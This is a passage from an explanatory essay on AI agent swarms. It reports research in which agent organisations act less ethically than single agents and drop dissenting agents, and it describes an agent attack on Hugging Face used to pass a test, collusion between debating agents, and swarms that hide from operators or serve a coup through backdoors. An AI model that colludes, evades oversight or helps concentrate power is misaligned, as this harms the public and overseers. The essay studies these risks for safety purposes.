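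The number of people giving instructions matters too. Pathways AI classifies swarms by how many leaders, AI providers and principals (people whose instructions the agents follow) they have. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had many leaders, but only one provider and arguably one principal. Claude Tag, an agent that serves a whole team through the messaging service Slack, already has several principals, who may want incompatible things. Pathways AI expects swarms that mix different companies' agents to behave in even more complicated ways.

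Agents that know different things may also reach different conclusions. Pathways AI predicts that companies will keep information within departments even when agents do most of the work. If each department's agents also learned through changes to their weights, they would become less alike until the company merged them again.

A swarm with one operator, one model and one task therefore has the best chance of acting as one. Conflicts would become more likely as the operator gave it more kinds of work and more users. But some division is useful. One proposed safety method has two AI systems debate while a judge looks for the truth, and Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it could fail if the debaters secretly worked together.

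### Organisations that behave worse than their members

Agents can also work together towards an assigned goal while breaking rules that each would follow alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running the same model. In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with an ethical concern.

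Ten of the tasks asked for a business plan, and each resembled a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide had allegedly pursued through discriminatory lending. The organisation's agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst and exchanged emails. The single agent received a list of these roles and simulated the discussion by itself. An AI judge scored the plans for business value and for ethics, using principles adapted from the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave.

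In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One task was to build a system that recommended news articles, where false stories attracted more views. The other was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. The researchers scored the programs by running them on new data.

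The table shows how far the organisations' average scores were above or below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents running Opus 4.1 refused to write a plan more often than the organisations did, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. But refusals accounted for only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap on the business plans. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which kind of system had written them also scored the organisations lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents.

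Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the agents' records. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore ethics, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents that did object also had little effect. In the consultancy, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the organisation stayed united partly by excluding dissenters. In one attempt at the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had itself written a more balanced program.

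The "can be" in the title matters because the pattern did not hold for every model. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored about as low on ethics as the organisations did. GPT-5-mini's organisations were often less effective than single agents, partly because their agents formatted emails incorrectly. The design of the two software tasks also made some of the result likely, since a team that found a cheaper way to treat patients would usually miss more cases of sepsis. In the consultancy, a plan counted as more effective if an AI judge preferred it, and nobody carried the plans out.

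The results for Opus 4.5 are encouraging, because the ethical gap between single agents and organisations nearly closed on the business plans and the sepsis task. On the news task, both became more ethical, but the gap stayed the same. Training a model to behave well alone can therefore improve its behaviour in groups, but a developer has to test the groups to find out whether it has.

### If the developer's leaders were in command

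A swarm that acted as one could give a few people control over a very large workforce. The strongest reason to worry about this is that people who seize power have always needed a lot of help, but a coup that used such a swarm could need very few conspirators. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how AI companies use their systems internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without proper oversight, they could start using it for their own ends.

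In an invented example, a plot needs 100 employees, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is over 99 per cent. If the plot instead uses 100 copies of a model that all make the same choice, the chance is only 5 per cent. Real copies would differ somewhat because they would have different instructions and information. But the plotters could divide the work so that no agent saw enough of it to object, much as the narrow roles in Shen and colleagues' consultancy kept ethics out of view.

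Shen and colleagues also tested organisations whose instructions told the agents to ignore ethics. The gap between organisations and single agents on the business plans widened, partly because single agents refused more often. On the sepsis task, single agents running Opus 4.1 would not send patients home when doing so would threaten their lives, even with explicit permission, while the organisations were more willing to put cost first. A group of agents might therefore be more likely than a single agent to obey someone with improper aims.

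Leaders who controlled a swarm would still need some way to turn its research into political or economic power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests several. If AI ran the main functions of a state, a dictator would no longer depend on people to run them. Conspirators might take over an automated army through a backdoor or secret instructions planted by insiders. A company with a temporary lead could try to make it permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation. In the extreme case, almost all power in the world could end up with one country, one company or even one person.

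Most of these routes depend on a government or an army handing important functions to AI before the systems are secure. They also take time, during which rivals could catch up or employees could expose the plan. But the agents would not need to develop their own goals. The operator already controls the chips and writes the first instructions, so an operator directing the agents is the most direct way for a coordination explosion to concentrate power.

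### If the collective pursued its own goals

The leaders might also lose control of the swarm. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of agents could have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members, as a corporation can.

Jørgensen and colleagues give a simple example of a goal that a system has but its parts don't. Actor-critic systems, which are common in reinforcement learning, have two parts. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at reward, but together they act like one agent that does, which someone examining the parts separately could miss. The example doesn't show a system departing from its makers' intentions, though, because programmers design actor-critic systems to seek rewards.

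The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of that danger, because OpenAI intended neither the group nor its target. But the agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test, so the attack is clearer evidence that a group can choose forbidden means than that it can develop new goals. The difference matters for prevention because OpenAI could have removed much of the motive by withdrawing the impossible tasks, whereas a group with lasting goals of its own would probably look for another way to achieve them.

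Such a collective would also have to keep running. The operator could switch off its chips, so the agents would need to hide what they were doing, persuade people to leave them alone or obtain computing power elsewhere. More agents could do more work, but they would also leave more messages and other traces for people to find.

### If capability spread across many firms

In the third outcome, no single group has command. RAND, an American non-profit research institution, published an essay in 2026 whose author argues that a distributed superintelligence already exists in the millions of models and agents used outside the leading laboratories. The author attributes their power to ordinary intelligence combined with machine advantages such as speed, very large memories and easy copying. As the agents spread and coordinate, they achieve things that no single model can. The author thinks rules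 for a few large laboratories would miss most of this activity, especially where people use models whose weights anyone can download.

The essay is persuasive about how widely AI has spread, but "superintelligence" is a strong word for the result. Genewein and colleagues would require such a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, and it is not obvious that many agents working for different people would do so. These agents would probably also fail Jørgensen and colleagues' test, because no single goal would predict what they all did.

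If many people had access to capable AI systems, it would be harder for one person to take control, but the systems could still cause harm that nobody intended. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing AI systems that book restaurant tables in San Francisco. The systems make false bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner. This happens even though every system does its job well, and no single commander is responsible or able to order the systems to stop.

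Capability might also become concentrated in large companies. Pathways AI applies the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that firms grow when it is cheaper to organise work internally and shrink when it is cheaper to buy it from others. Agents should reduce both costs, which would help people who work for themselves as well as large companies. Pathways AI expects large companies to gain more because they have more capital and internal data. They can also combine what their agents learn in different departments, while privacy and security would prevent separate firms from sharing in this way.

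Connections between companies' agents could instead let a capable network grow across many firms. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared communication standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol, which make it easier for one company's agent to find and use another's. The network could grow very quickly if connecting agents became almost effortless. If connecting them stayed difficult, the most capable collectives would probably remain inside the companies that owned the most chips.

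### Why tests of single agents miss this

Developers usually test one agent on a fixed set of problems. This shows what the agent does with a whole task, but in a swarm it may see only a harmless part. Shen and colleagues cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who showed that people could obtain dangerous knowledge by dividing a task among safe models. Each model could pass its own safety test and still contribute to the harm.

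Fixed tests also do not respond to the agent. Trivedi and colleagues point out that people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour once a new system is in use. Their example is pricing programs that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Testing one program against a fixed market would not have revealed this, because the high prices depended on the other programs' responses.

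Responsibility is also harder to trace in a group. When thousands of agents each contribute a little to a decision, an investigator may not be able to identify one that caused it. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

### What people could measure instead

The most direct test is to give the same tasks to groups of different sizes and record how well they do and how often they break the rules. Most of the experiments on team size recorded only how well the groups did. Shen and colleagues recorded both measures for 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how the organisation was arranged. Nobody knows whether that would hold for a thousand agents. Testers would also need to vary how well the agents can communicate, in case there is a phase transition.

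A second measure is the number of hand-overs between a person's request and the agent that does the work. Suppose each agent includes a safety rule in its briefs nine times out of ten (an invented figure). After two hand-overs, 81 per cent of the agents would still have the rule. After six, which is enough to create a tree of over a million agents, only 53 per cent would. An operator could reduce this loss by having the scaffold add the rule to every brief.

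The share of work that agents do for other agents could also be revealing, but it can be high even when all the work serves one person's request. If one agent starts ten subagents to carry out that request and each of those starts ten more, 110 of the 111 agents are working for another agent. A more useful figure would be the share of work that nobody can trace to a human request. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did something similar when they traced assignments back to one coordinator. Companies could trace work routinely if their scaffolds recorded who had asked for each task, but agents that used an unauthorised channel would not appear in those records.

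Tomašev and colleagues also suggest monitoring which agents communicate with each other. Agents that kept exchanging large amounts of information over a long period might be forming a lasting core within a wider network. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that any group of agents can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They recommend watching trends in these measures, because a collective that gradually became more capable might never cross an obvious threshold.

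None of these measures shows directly whether a group has a goal. To test for one, researchers could adapt Jørgensen and colleagues' test by changing what a group of agents stood to gain and checking whether it responded as a single planner would. If they blocked one route to a suspected goal and the whole group switched to another route, that would be evidence that the group was pursuing that goal. This would require a sealed environment and many repeated runs, and researchers might have to try several possible goals before finding one that predicted what the group did.
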